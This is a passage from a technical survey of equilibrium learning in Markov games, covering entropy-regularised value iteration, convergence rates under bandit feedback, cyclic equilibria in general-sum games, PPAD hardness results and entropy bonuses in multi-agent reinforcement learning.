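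Their example has two actions per player. If the row player picks its first action, it loses with probability 2/3 − x against the first column and 1/3 + x against the second. If it picks its second action, the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. Here x is small, and the row player doesn't know its sign. An equal mix of the two columns is optimal for the column player either way. Against that mix, the row player loses half the time whichever action it picks, so it learns nothing about x.

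If the column player's mix is off by δ, the sign of x changes the row player's losses by an amount proportional to δx, which takes about 1/(δx)² rounds to detect. If δ stayed large, the row player would learn the sign quickly, with an error of order t^(−1/2). But the column player's policy must also converge. If δ shrinks with the error, so that δ is about as small as x, the row player needs about x⁻⁴ rounds, which gives a rate of t^(−1/4).

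This limit applies to the root-mean-square gap and to stricter measures. For the average gap, Fiegel and colleagues prove a lower bound of t^(−1/3). If players could see each other's actions, they could estimate the matrix directly and reach a rate of t^(−1/2).

A follow-up by the same group, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, proves a convergence rate of t^(−1/4) up to logarithmic factors, with high probability and at every round. The group's earlier algorithms either needed randomness shared between the players or had guarantees only near a round chosen in advance. The new algorithm lowers the temperature like t^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor, and the step size like t^(−3/4). Their product is roughly 1/t, so round t removes a fraction of about 1/t of the squared error, while noise in the sampled rewards adds an amount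 proportional to the squared step size, t^(−3/2). These balance when the squared error is of order t^(−1/2). The proof tracks the size of the regularised gradient rather than the distance to the QRE, which makes it easier to change the temperature at every round. The group expects the constants to be high in theory but reasonable in practice.

### A temperature that waits for the values

In a Markov game, the players must also estimate the values of future states, and these estimates change the matrices they are learning to play. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) nevertheless proves the same rate of t^(−1/4). The best previous rate for the policies played in every round was t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any fixed ν > 0. Making the gap ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds under the new bound, compared with more than a billion times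 as many under the old one. A matrix game is a Markov game with one state, so the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues also applies to Markov games, and the exponent cannot be improved.

Each player keeps an estimate w(s) of the value of every state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. When it visits state s, receives the reward r and moves to s′, it computes the target

Y = (1−γ) r + γ w(s′)

It then adjusts its policy in s with a log-barrier update and moves a running average z(s) slightly towards Y. The estimates w and the temperature stay fixed until every state has been visited at least once, so the matrix for a rarely visited state cannot change several times before the players have had a chance to respond. Each w(s) then moves a fraction β of the way towards z(s), but never by more than βτ.

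The temperature falls at the same moment. If D is the largest difference between z and w in any state, the update is

new τ = τ × [1 − k τ/max(τ, D)], where k = β / (2(1/(1−γ) + √(|A| + |B|)))

With γ = 0.9 and two actions per player, k is β/24. The temperature drops by this fraction if the estimates are within τ of their running averages, and by a tenth of this fraction if they are off by 10τ.

The slowdown is necessary because each update can move w only a limited distance. A value estimate that lags far behind its target moves βτ towards it at each update, but the target can move away by γβτ, so the gap may shrink by only (1−γ)βτ. Without the slowdown, τ would fall so fast that the corrections became too small before the estimates had caught up, and the policies would settle on equilibria of the wrong matrices.

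The rate follows from how the step sizes depend on the temperature τ. At low temperatures, β is proportional to τ⁴, so the number of updates needed to reach a given τ grows as τ⁻⁴. The duality gap is proportional to τ, up to logarithmic factors.

The players don't need to communicate, because each can work out the other's reward from its own and so compute the same w, z and τ. They also don't need to know in advance how long the game will last. If the opponent's policy converges to something other than an equilibrium, a player using the algorithm approaches the best response to it. However, Zhang requires only that a constant in the step sizes be "sufficiently small", without giving it a value, so the theorem can't be used to predict how many rounds a particular game would take.

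### Keeping exploration alive

Zhang's proof also assumes that the expected number of rounds to get from any state to any other is below a fixed bound, whatever stationary policies the players use. Many games violate this assumption. *Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives an example in which one player can keep the game from ever reaching a certain state by always choosing the same action.

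The only assumption is that some pair of policies visits every state and mixes in finite time. The players' own policies must therefore keep exploring, but with Shannon entropy they almost stop doing so at low temperatures. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an action can be worse than the best one by almost 10. At τ = 0.1, softmax gives such an action a probability of about exp(−100), so a state that can be reached only through that action is almost never visited. Under Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2, the probability is about τ²/10², or 1 in 10,000. The time needed to visit every state then grows only polynomially in 1/τ, so the algorithm can lower the temperature far enough to remove the bias caused by regularisation. Earlier algorithms that used softmax under similar assumptions converged only to a biased equilibrium.

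Ouhamma and Kamgarpour are, to their knowledge, the first to find approximate equilibria in polynomial time without the stronger assumptions. Their method isn't practical, because the polynomial is ε⁻⁸⁰ and the algorithm needs to know how quickly the unknown exploring policies mix.

The growth in the number of steps for a tenfold smaller gap, ignoring logarithms, shows how much the available information matters:

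| Algorithm | What the players know or assume | Growth in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cen, Wei and Chi, nested loops | exact payoffs of their own actions | 10 |
| Cen and colleagues, single loop | the same, plus the opponent's entropy | 10 |
| Zeng and colleagues | exact gradients | 1,000 |
| Zhang | own rewards; all policies reach all states | 10⁴ |
| Ouhamma and Kamgarpour | own rewards; some policies reach all states | 10⁸⁰ |

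### Fixed data and larger networks

Sometimes the players cannot interact with the game and must learn from a fixed set of n recorded trajectories. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this case with a penalty for departing from reference policies. The method estimates the Q-values by regression, working backwards from the last round, and solves the regularised matrix game at each stage. If the data cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium, the duality gap shrinks like 1/n, whereas earlier bounds without regularisation were of order 1/√n.

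The faster rate applies to the gap in the regularised game at a fixed temperature τ. Because the regularised objective is curved, an error of size e in the Q-values reduces a player's payoff by only about e²/τ, which is of order 1/(nτ) when e is of order 1/√n. In the original game, the penalty adds a bias proportional to τ. If the constants in the theorem behave like this simple estimate, the sum of the two errors is smallest when τ is of order 1/√n, which gives the old rate of 1/√n again. The result of Chen and colleagues is therefore most useful when staying close to the reference policies is a goal in itself.

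*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* extends the single-loop algorithm to N players on a network. Each player's reward is a sum of terms, each depending on that player and one neighbour, and all the players' rewards add up to zero. For games with H rounds and at most |A| actions per player, the policies reach an ε-approximate equilibrium after about N²H³ log|A|/ε steps, up to further logarithmic factors. The players know the full model and announce their policies after every step. In the experiments, the number of steps also grew roughly in proportion to 1/ε as the temperature fell.

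The theorem does not cover discounted games without a last round. In those games, computing even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The two-player contraction proof relied on the value of a matrix being a max–min, and there is no such formula for each player's payoff with three or more players. A fixed last round makes the contraction unnecessary, since the values can be computed one round at a time, starting from the last.

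## Value iteration in general-sum games

Shapley's method needs a single value for each state's payoff matrix, but when rewards are not exactly opposed, equilibria of the same matrix can have different payoffs. In the stag hunt, for example, each hunter's payoff could be 10, 7 or 5, depending on which equilibrium they play. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) gives this as a reason why Shapley's method has no general-sum counterpart.

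One can try to get around the problem with a rule that picks an equilibrium from any one-round game. Given guesses Vᵢ for the values, compute

Qᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)

for every agent i and joint action a. (In earlier sections a Q-value belonged to an agent's own action, but here it belongs to a joint action.) The rule treats these numbers as the payoffs of a one-round game and picks an equilibrium of it. Each agent's expected payoff in that equilibrium becomes its new Vᵢ(s), and the process repeats.

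The rule may pick a Nash equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each agent its own action, and no agent gains by disobeying. The utilitarian rule, for example, picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) reports that learning algorithms built on such rules had converged to stationary equilibria on a set of general-sum test games, so there was some reason to hope for a general convergence theorem.

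### A game with two states

The same three researchers found a game in which the choice of rule hardly matters and the iteration still fails. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, use two players and two states, with γ = 3/4. Player 1 decides in state A and player 2 decides in state B. Each can keep the game in its own state or send it to the other:

| State and action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
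|---|---|---|---|
| A, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | A |
| A, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | B |
| B, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | B |
| B, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | A |

No pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium, because the players' best responses form a cycle. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 does best to send, because it then earns 3 in every later round. If player 1 always sends, player 2 does best to send, because it collects 3 every time the game comes back. If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing from sending and prefers to keep. If player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep.

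All these preferences are strict, so a player who faces a deterministic opponent has only one best response, and it is deterministic. In a stationary equilibrium both players must therefore mix, which means that each is indifferent in its own state. Let x and y be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 send. Player 1 could keep forever, so V₁(A) = 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4. Sending must be worth the same, so (3/4)V₁(B) = 4 and V₁(B) = 16/3. In state B, player 1's payoff is 3 + 4 = 7 if player 2 keeps and (3/4) × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. Hence

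7(1 − y) + 3y = 16/3, which gives y = 5/12

By the same reasoning V₂(B) = 4 and V₂(A) = 16/3. In state A, player 2's payoff is 3 + 3 = 6 if player 1 sends and 4 if player 1 keeps, so

6x + 4(1 − x) = 16/3, which gives x = 2/3

Both players have to randomise, even though they take turns and no information is hidden. As in matching pennies, each player randomises with the probability that makes the other indifferent between actions.

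### Q-values that fit many policies

At this equilibrium, each player's two actions both have a Q-value of 4 in that player's own state. The correct Q-values therefore imply that both players are indifferent, but don't determine how they should mix.

A better tie-breaking rule cannot solve this. Suppose we add z to player 1's reward when it sends, and also to its reward when player 2 keeps. For player 1 to remain indifferent in state A, V₁(B) must fall to 16/3 − 4z/3. Player 1's Q-value when player 2 keeps is then

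3 + z + (3/4)(16/3 − 4z/3) = 7

exactly as before, and none of the other Q-values change either. But the equilibrium policy does change, because 7 − 4y must equal the new V₁(B):

y = 5/12 + z/3

At z = 1, for example, player 2 sends with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12. Greenwald and colleagues give this family for z between −1 and 7/4. A program that computes its policy from the Q-values alone returns the same policy for every game in the family, so that policy can be an equilibrium for at most one value of z. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every two-player game of this type with two states, at most two actions and no deterministic stationary equilibrium, there is another game with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium.

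They mention storing the state values alongside the Q-values as a possible solution. In this game, V₁(B) = 7 − 4y does determine y. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, use a similar fact for all two-player turn-based games. Given the values of a stationary equilibrium, one can efficiently compute a corresponding policy, though finding the values is harder.

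### A cycle of length five

Starting from zero, the iteration compares keeping with sending in each state, and the player who decides there takes the higher Q-value. The choices repeat every five steps from the very beginning, while the values approach the ones in this table:

| Steps | Player 1 in A | Player 2 in B | V₁(A) | V₁(B) | V₂(A) | V₂(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 11, … | keep | keep | 5.19 | 8.13 | 2.62 | 4.37 |
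| 2, 7, 12, … | send | keep | 6.10 | 9.10 | 6.28 | 4.28 |
| 3, 8, 13, … | send | send | 6.82 | 4.57 | 6.21 | 4.71 |
| 4, 9, 14, … | keep | send | 6.12 | 5.12 | 4.66 | 4.66 |
| 5, 10, 15, … | keep | keep | 5.59 | 6.84 | 3.49 | 4.49 |

The stationary equilibrium has values 4, 5.33, 5.33 and 4, but the iteration never converges to these values from a start at zero. The two Q-values that a player compares always differ by at least 1/16, so there are no ties and every selection rule makes the same choices. Zinkevich and colleagues use this game to prove that no rule of this kind converges to the equilibrium values from a start at zero. They also prove that the utilitarian rule fails from every starting point in every game of the type described above. In this game, it moves away from the equilibrium values even when it starts exactly there, because it breaks player 1's tie in favour of player 2,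 which makes player 1 send for certain and raises V₂(A) from 16/3 to 6.

The contraction argument fails for the player who isn't deciding. When player 1 decides, the maximum of player 1's Q-values changes by no more than the Q-values do. But a tiny change in those Q-values can switch player 1 from keeping to sending, which changes player 2's value by 2 near the equilibrium.

Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) also announce a counterexample for discounted games in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*. Under any fixed rule for selecting Nash equilibria, the current policies are infinitely often not even an approximate equilibrium.

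Some rules do converge, but to policies that are not in equilibrium. In pessimistic value iteration, each player's policy is computed as if the opponent will do the most harm, and here both players keep. Player 1 then earns 4 from state A when it could earn 9 by sending. In an optimistic version, each policy is computed as if the opponent will help, so both players send and player 1 earns nothing. Kearns and colleagues prove that the pessimistic version always finds each player's security policy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff, but in a general-sum game these policies need not be best responses to each other.

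### Reading the cycle as a policy

Zinkevich and colleagues propose accepting the cycle and looking for a cyclic equilibrium instead of a stationary one. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players use in order, one per round, and then repeat. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any point in the cycle. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium whose cycle has length one.

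The five policies in the table form a cyclic equilibrium if the players use them in reverse order, from the bottom row to the top. The order reverses because each step of value iteration adds a round at the front of the game, so the players next use the policy from the previous step. In every row, the player who decides takes its better action given what will follow, so no player gains by deviating. At every stage of the cycle, each player also gets more in its own state than the 4 it earns in the stationary equilibrium.

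The players need a common clock to follow the cycle. They also cannot replace the cycle with its average. Each player sends in two of the five policies, so the average is to send with probability 0.4, but if player 2 does this in every round, player 1 strictly prefers to send.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that, for the utilitarian rule and games of this type, the iteration reaches an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many steps from any starting values. In any game, if the values at two steps k apart differ by at most ε, the policies in between form a cyclic equilibrium to within εγ/(1 − γᵏ). The values stay in a bounded region, so two of them must eventually be close, but there is no useful general bound on how long that takes or how long the cycle will be.

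Their experiments suggest that value iteration usually reaches a cycle quickly. They generated 1,000 random turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions, with whole-number rewards from 0 to 99, deterministic transitions and γ = 0.75. After 1,000 steps, value iteration had found a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99% of the games. Among the games where it failed to reach a stationary equilibrium, 48% had no deterministic stationary equilibrium. The rest did have one, so value iteration can fail even in games that don't require mixing.

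They also tested 100 random games with simultaneous moves for each number of states. The utilitarian rule found a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of them. Stationary equilibria became rarer as the games grew. With ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight rules they tried converged to a stationary equilibrium in 26% of the games. Random games may not resemble the ones people care about, but Greenwald and colleagues also found cycles in a small grid game and in a model of automated pricing.

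### Adding entropy

Now give each player the entropy bonus in the state where it decides. The softmax is the only equilibrium of the one-round game there, so we no longer need a selection rule. At a fixed point of soft value iteration,

log(x/(1−x)) = [Q₁(A, send) − Q₁(A, keep)]/τ

and likewise for y in state B. The Q-values therefore do determine the policy at every positive temperature.

They do so through very small differences. For x to approach 2/3 as τ falls, player 1's Q-value for sending must exceed its Q-value for keeping by about τ log 2. For y to approach 5/12, player 2's Q-value for sending must be about 0.34τ lower than its Q-value for keeping, since log(5/7) ≈ −0.34. In the twin game with z = 1, player 2's Q-value for sending is instead higher by about τ log 3. Only these gaps distinguish the policies of the two games, and they vanish in the limit. At τ = 0.01, an error of 0.007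 in player 1's gap can change its odds of sending from 2:1 to even.

So the entropy bonus repairs the problem of identifying the policy, at a price in precision. Does it also make the iteration converge?

### Where soft value iteration stops converging

We can answer this for the two-state game by following a small error through one step. Only differences between states affect the players' choices, so let d₁ be the error in V₁(B) − V₁(A) and d₂ the error in V₂(A) − V₂(B). The softmax turns them into errors in the probabilities:

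change in x = x(1−x) γ d₁/τ

change in y = y(1−y) γ d₂/τ

Each player's probability matters to the other player. Let G₂ be what player 2 gains when player 1 sends instead of keeping, and G₁ what player 1 gains when player 2 keeps instead of sending:

G₁ = 3 + γ[V₁(B) − V₁(A)]

G₂ = 3 − γ[V₂(A) − V₂(B)]

A change in a player's own policy has no first-order effect on its own soft value. Putting everything together, one step of the iteration gives

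new d₁ = γ(1−x−y) d₁ − (γ/τ) y(1−y) G₁ d₂

new d₂ = γ(1−x−y) d₂ + (γ/τ) x(1−x) G₂ d₁

The last terms have opposite signs, so the errors chase each other in a spiral. The eigenvalues, which show how much the spiral grows or shrinks per step, are

γ(1−x−y) ± i (γ/τ) √(x(1−x) y(1−y) G₁G₂)

The only other errors are equal shifts in both of a player's values, and these shrink by a factor of γ. The iteration therefore converges near the fixed point if the eigenvalues have size below 1, and the errors grow if the size is above 1. Solving for the fixed point numerically gives:

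| τ | x | y | Player 1's gap, send − keep | Player 2's gap, send − keep | Size of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.283 | −0.146 | −0.928 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.535 | 0.289 | 0.083 | −0.540 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.560 | 0.295 | 0.120 | −0.435 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.377 | 0.069 | −0.050 | 4.95 |
| limit | 0.667 | 0.417 | 0 | 0 | unbounded |

The iteration has exactly one fixed point at each of these temperatures. As τ falls, the fixed points approach the stationary equilibrium, because every limit of QREs is a Nash equilibrium and this game has only one. But below τ ≈ 0.546 the iteration no longer converges to them. At low temperatures the eigenvalues have size about 0.49/τ, so the fixed point repels the iteration more strongly as it approaches the equilibrium.

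At τ = 0.01, the smallest difference in the earlier cycle, 1/16, gives odds of about 500 to 1. Soft value iteration starting from zero therefore follows almost the same five-step cycle as the version without entropy. As τ goes to zero, the iterates approach that cycle, even though the fixed points converge to a stationary equilibrium. For a single agent and for two-player zero-sum games, value iteration can still converge to the optimal values if the temperature is lowered during the iteration. Here, any schedule that goes to zero enters the range where the fixed point is unstable.

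In this game, the fixed point becomes stable again if each update moves the values only a small enough fraction α of the way to their new estimates. The calculation gives an upper limit on α of about 0.08 at τ = 0.1 and about 0.0009 at τ = 0.01, so the limit shrinks like τ². This damping works only because the error spirals. At a fixed point with a real eigenvalue above 1, the error grows for any positive α.

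*Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) also tested averaging in a game with this structure, but with a different kind of play. In each state, a learner adjusts its play until no fixed action would have done much better in hindsight. The average policies and average Q-values approached the stationary equilibrium.

### High temperatures and risk aversion

For turn-taking games with two actions per state, a simple bound shows when soft value iteration must converge. Let G be the most that one player's choice can change another player's Q-value. If no guess changes by more than d, the deciding player's probability of either action changes by at most γd/(2τ), and another player's value by at most γd(1 + G/(2τ)). The iteration is a contraction if

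τ > γG/(2(1−γ))

In the two-state game, G is about 4 near the equilibrium, so the condition requires τ to exceed roughly 6, eleven times the true threshold. The condition is much weaker if the players hardly affect each other.

The same conflict arises in games with large populations. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that its solutions are close to Nash equilibria when the temperature is low, but it guarantees a contraction only when the temperature is high.

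*Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (Zhang and Mazumdar, 2025) considers players who are risk-averse and use regularised responses. Under certain conditions, each state's game then has a unique equilibrium, the operator that solves these games is a contraction, and its fixed point gives an equilibrium between such players in the whole Markov game. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) builds a learning algorithm on a slightly simpler version of the operator.

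This is a good result if the players really are risk-averse and imprecise. It can't give a general method for finding Nash equilibria, because when both modifications are close to zero, the operator is close to the one that cycles in the two-state game. The conditions for contraction must therefore fail at some point as the modifications shrink towards zero.

### Why no quick method is likely

A cleverer iteration might still avoid all this. Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that one could do so quickly in every game.

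The relevant class, PPAD, consists of search problems that always have a solution, for much the same reason that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-round game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in the class, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2023), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, study coarse correlated equilibrium, which is less demanding than Nash equilibrium. A referee recommends actions as before, but a player who wants to deviate must decide to ignore the referee before hearing any recommendation. Linear programming finds such an equilibrium efficiently in a one-round game. Finding one in stationary policies for a game with several states is PPAD-hard, even with two players who take turns, γ = 1/2 and a fixed error tolerance.

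The hardness proof builds a game out of a circuit. In each state, one player chooses between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing 1 represents the value at one point in the circuit. The rewards and transitions make deviating profitable for a player whenever a gate's output is wrong, so any approximate equilibrium gives a solution to the circuit. Since only one player acts in each state, correlation between players' actions has no effect, and a coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

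The simplest construction, in Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, needs a new player for every state. Daskalakis and colleagues reduce the number of players to two by rearranging the circuit so that the rewards for different gates do not conflict. Their result requires the equilibrium to hold from every state. If it only has to hold on average over the starting states, they prove hardness for a tolerance that shrinks with the number of states, but their proof for a fixed tolerance relies on an unproved conjecture.

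Hansen and Nie simplify the proof and give an explicit tolerance of about 0.0006, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With two actions and rewards on this scale, no player in a QRE can gain more than τ log 2 by deviating. At τ = 0.0008 this bound is about 0.00055, which is below the tolerance, so finding QREs at that temperature is already PPAD-hard. This also applies to methods that follow the path of QREs from high temperatures, which are guaranteed to reach their target but not in a reasonable number of steps.

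Hansen and Nie also show that the two-player turn-taking problem is in PPAD. If the game's numbers are rational, it has an equilibrium with rational probabilities, which Lemke's algorithm, a classical pivoting method, can find in principle. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium can have irrational probabilities.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is hard even when control does not alternate between players. It remains PPAD-complete when one player controls every transition and both affect the rewards. If the other players alone determine the rewards, the problem becomes easy, because one can solve a one-round game in each state for those players and then a single-agent problem for the player who controls the transitions.

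The hardness of zero-sum networks, mentioned earlier, follows from that of two-player games. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, take a hard two-player game and add a third player who never acts. This player's payoff cancels the combined payoff of the other two, which makes the game zero-sum. Star-shaped networks, where every interaction involves the same central player, are the exception. In these networks, fictitious play, in which players best-respond to their opponents' past behaviour, converges to a stationary equilibrium.

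### Finite horizons

Garrido-Merchán concludes from these results that dynamic programming has no general-sum counterpart outside special classes of games. This is right for stationary policies, but not for games with a fixed number of rounds, where value iteration works with any selection rule.

Kearns and colleagues prove this by induction. In the last round, the players use an equilibrium of the reward matrix. In an earlier round, suppose the players will follow the computed policies from the next round on. The Q-values then equal the true total reward for each joint action, so no player gains by deviating from the chosen equilibrium now, and by the induction hypothesis none gains by deviating later. The policies depend on the number of rounds left.

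A discounted game is close to a finite-horizon game because distant rewards count for little. In the two-state game, all rewards after the first 40 rounds are worth at most 12 × 0.75⁴⁰, or about 0.0001. If the players run value iteration for 40 steps, play the resulting policies in reverse order and then do anything afterwards, neither can gain more than that by deviating. So although the iterates never converge, they give an approximate equilibrium in which the policies depend on the round number.

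Computing a Nash equilibrium in each state can be hard, but a coarse correlated equilibrium can be found with a linear programme. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns non-stationary coarse correlated equilibria when the game is not known in advance. The number of plays it needs grows polynomially, even in the number of players, but the players must share a source of random bits.

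Kearns and colleagues needed something similar for a version of the algorithm that samples future states instead of considering all of them. Small differences between two players' samples could lead the players to select different equilibria, so both must use the same run.

### Keeping every equilibrium value

Stopping the game at a fixed round can remove equilibria that depend on future play. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, give an example in which play continues only while both players cooperate. With γ = 2/3, permanent cooperation is an equilibrium of the infinite game. If the last round is known, both players defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start, however long the game is.

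Their algorithm avoids this by storing a set of payoff combinations for each state instead of one number per player. The set contains every combination that some correlated equilibrium might achieve from that state. Each step keeps only the combinations that the players can support with an immediate joint action and promised payoffs from the sets of the next states. Since policies may depend on the history of play, the promised payoffs can differ according to what the players do.

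The update is monotone, meaning that larger input sets give larger output sets. It is not a contraction, but monotonicity is enough for the sets to converge to the largest fixed point, which contains exactly the achievable payoffs. If the players' incentive constraints may be violated by up to δ, value iteration finds a policy within ε of the best equilibrium in a finite number of steps. The running time is polynomial in 1/(εδ(1−γ)) raised to the power n + 1, where n is the number of agents, so it grows quickly with more agents.

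### Shared rewards

If all agents receive the same reward, a central planner can treat the joint action as the action of a single agent. The maximum over joint actions replaces the selection rule, and the earlier contraction proof applies unchanged. With an entropy bonus for the joint policy, soft value iteration also converges at every temperature.

However, the resulting softmax is a distribution over joint actions, which agents who randomise separately may be unable to play. In the earlier matching game, agents following the joint softmax at a low temperature play each matching pair about half the time and earn close to 1, while separate agents who mix equally earn only 1/2. To do better they need a shared random signal or a convention about which pair to play. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about exact optimisation, where solving the planner's problem gives the optimal value, but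 separate agents still do not know which of several optimal joint actions the others will choose.

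## What the temperature does in trained agents

An entropy bonus can help agents that learn by trial and error in two ways. It keeps an agent trying actions that look bad so far, which gives it a chance to notice that it has underestimated one. It also makes each agent's response to the others unique and smooth, which can steady their learning and, at high enough temperatures, leaves them a single equilibrium. An agent that knew every payoff in advance would not need to explore, but without the bonus its response could still change abruptly when the other agents' policies changed slightly. Experiments with neural networks usually change exploration and stability together, and often other parts of the algorithm too, so isolating the effect of the entropy bonus takes some care.

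### Shared rewards

*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that all receive the same reward. Its algorithm, heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic (HASAC), adds τ times the sum of the agents' policy entropies to that reward. A central network estimates soft Q-values for joint actions. The agents update their policies one at a time in a random order, each accounting for the updates already made. In the exact version of the algorithm, no update lowers the regularised return, and the policies converge to a QRE. The shared reward makes this easier to prove because all the agents maximise the same objective.

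In the smallest test run by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, two agents each pick A, B or C. They earn 5 if both pick A, 10 if both pick B and 20 if both pick C, and each of these pairs is an equilibrium. Both agents start by picking A 60% of the time. HAPPO and MAPPO, two standard methods that maximise reward alone here, settled on A, while HASAC, which adds an entropy bonus, settled on C. The researchers attribute this to exploration. But they also calculated exactly where HAPPO and MAPPO would end up, which was still A, so ignorance of the payoffs can't be the whole explanation. The bonus presumably also changed which equilibrium the agents moved towards, by shifting them back towards picking the three options equally often.

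That pull isn't always desirable. In the earlier stag hunt, where each hunter has its own reward, hunters who both start out choosing stag 90% of the time stay with stag if they follow their rewards alone. At τ = 1, however, the only QRE has them choosing stag 2% of the time.

HASAC had the best result on 31 of the 35 larger tasks, which included StarCraft battles, simulated robots and football. It won at least 90% of games on seven of eight StarCraft maps, after 10 to 40 million training steps. On one of the hardest maps it won 95%, against 85% for MAPPO and 76% for HAPPO. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus, because HASAC can also reuse old experience, while HAPPO and MAPPO need fresh data for every update. Nor is the bonus enough by itself, since FOP, an earlier maximum-entropy method, had a median win rate of zero on three of the eight maps.

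The closest thing to a controlled test compared HASAC, on a simulated walking robot split among four agents, with a version that had deterministic policies, fixed random noise for exploration and no entropy in the objective. HASAC did better and varied less between runs. Since both versions explored, the advantage must come from how HASAC explored or from its objective. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues varied only the temperature, intermediate values did best. The agents neglected the reward at high temperatures and got stuck at a poor equilibrium at low ones.

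### Letting the algorithm set the temperature

HASAC can also tune its own temperature, using a method from single-agent soft actor-critic. The user chooses a target entropy H̄, and the algorithm repeatedly applies

new τ = τ − h (H − H̄)

where H is the policy's current average entropy and h is a small step size. If the policy is more random than the target, τ falls, and if it is less random, τ rises.

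Suppose an agent has two actions and a target entropy of 0.325, the entropy of a 90–10 split. If one action is better by 1, τ settles at 1/log 9, or about 0.46. If all rewards are ten times as large, τ settles at about 4.6 and the policy is the same. The user therefore doesn't have to match τ to the scale of the rewards. But the agent will pick the worse action 10% of the time however much worse it is, and more training won't change that unless the target falls.

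In a competitive game, an entropy target can also be too low. The QRE of matching pennies is an even mix with an entropy of 0.693 at every temperature. With a target of 0.325, the rule would keep lowering τ until the players' learning became unstable.

### Hidden information

Stability should matter more in games with hidden information, because players often have to mix. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained agents on five two-player zero-sum games. One was a version of liar's dice, and the others were versions of noughts and crosses and 3×3 Hex in which the players can't see each other's moves. The games each have roughly 6 to 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart).

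The study compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, it tried 50 random settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. It measured exploitability exactly, defining it as the average return of a best-responding opponent who plays each role half the time.

Three of the algorithms were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). MMD penalises both departures from a fixed reference policy and changes to the current policy. Most of the others build on game-solving techniques such as fictitious play and regret minimisation. The general methods performed best, and about equally well, although researchers had mostly treated PPO as a weak baseline for such games.

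PPO's poor reputation may be due to entropy coefficients that are set too low. Average exploitability for the general methods was lowest with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Those defaults may be fine for a single agent with a deterministic optimum. Rudolph and colleagues drew each setting independently and averaged over about 100 configurations for each of the seven coefficients, so the other settings roughly average out. The averages are therefore fairly good evidence for the effect of entropy alone. However, the coefficients ranged only from about 0.006 to 0.4, with none at zero, and stayed constant within each run.

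PPO's coefficient is also only roughly a temperature, because these implementations divide the estimated advantages (how much better an action did than expected) by their standard deviation before adding the bonus. A coefficient c therefore acts like a temperature τ of c times that standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.5, a coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to τ = 0.05. If the advantages shrink during training, τ falls too. PPO also adds the bonus only to the current decision, so its natural target is the QRE of agents who choose noisily.

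These experiments can't separate the two uses of entropy, since a low coefficient might have hurt by ending exploration too early or by letting the players cycle. The stabilising effect has some theoretical support. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that a policy-gradient method in self-play can reach a regularised Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. The guarantee is for the best policy found during training, which need not be the last one.

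### Board games without search

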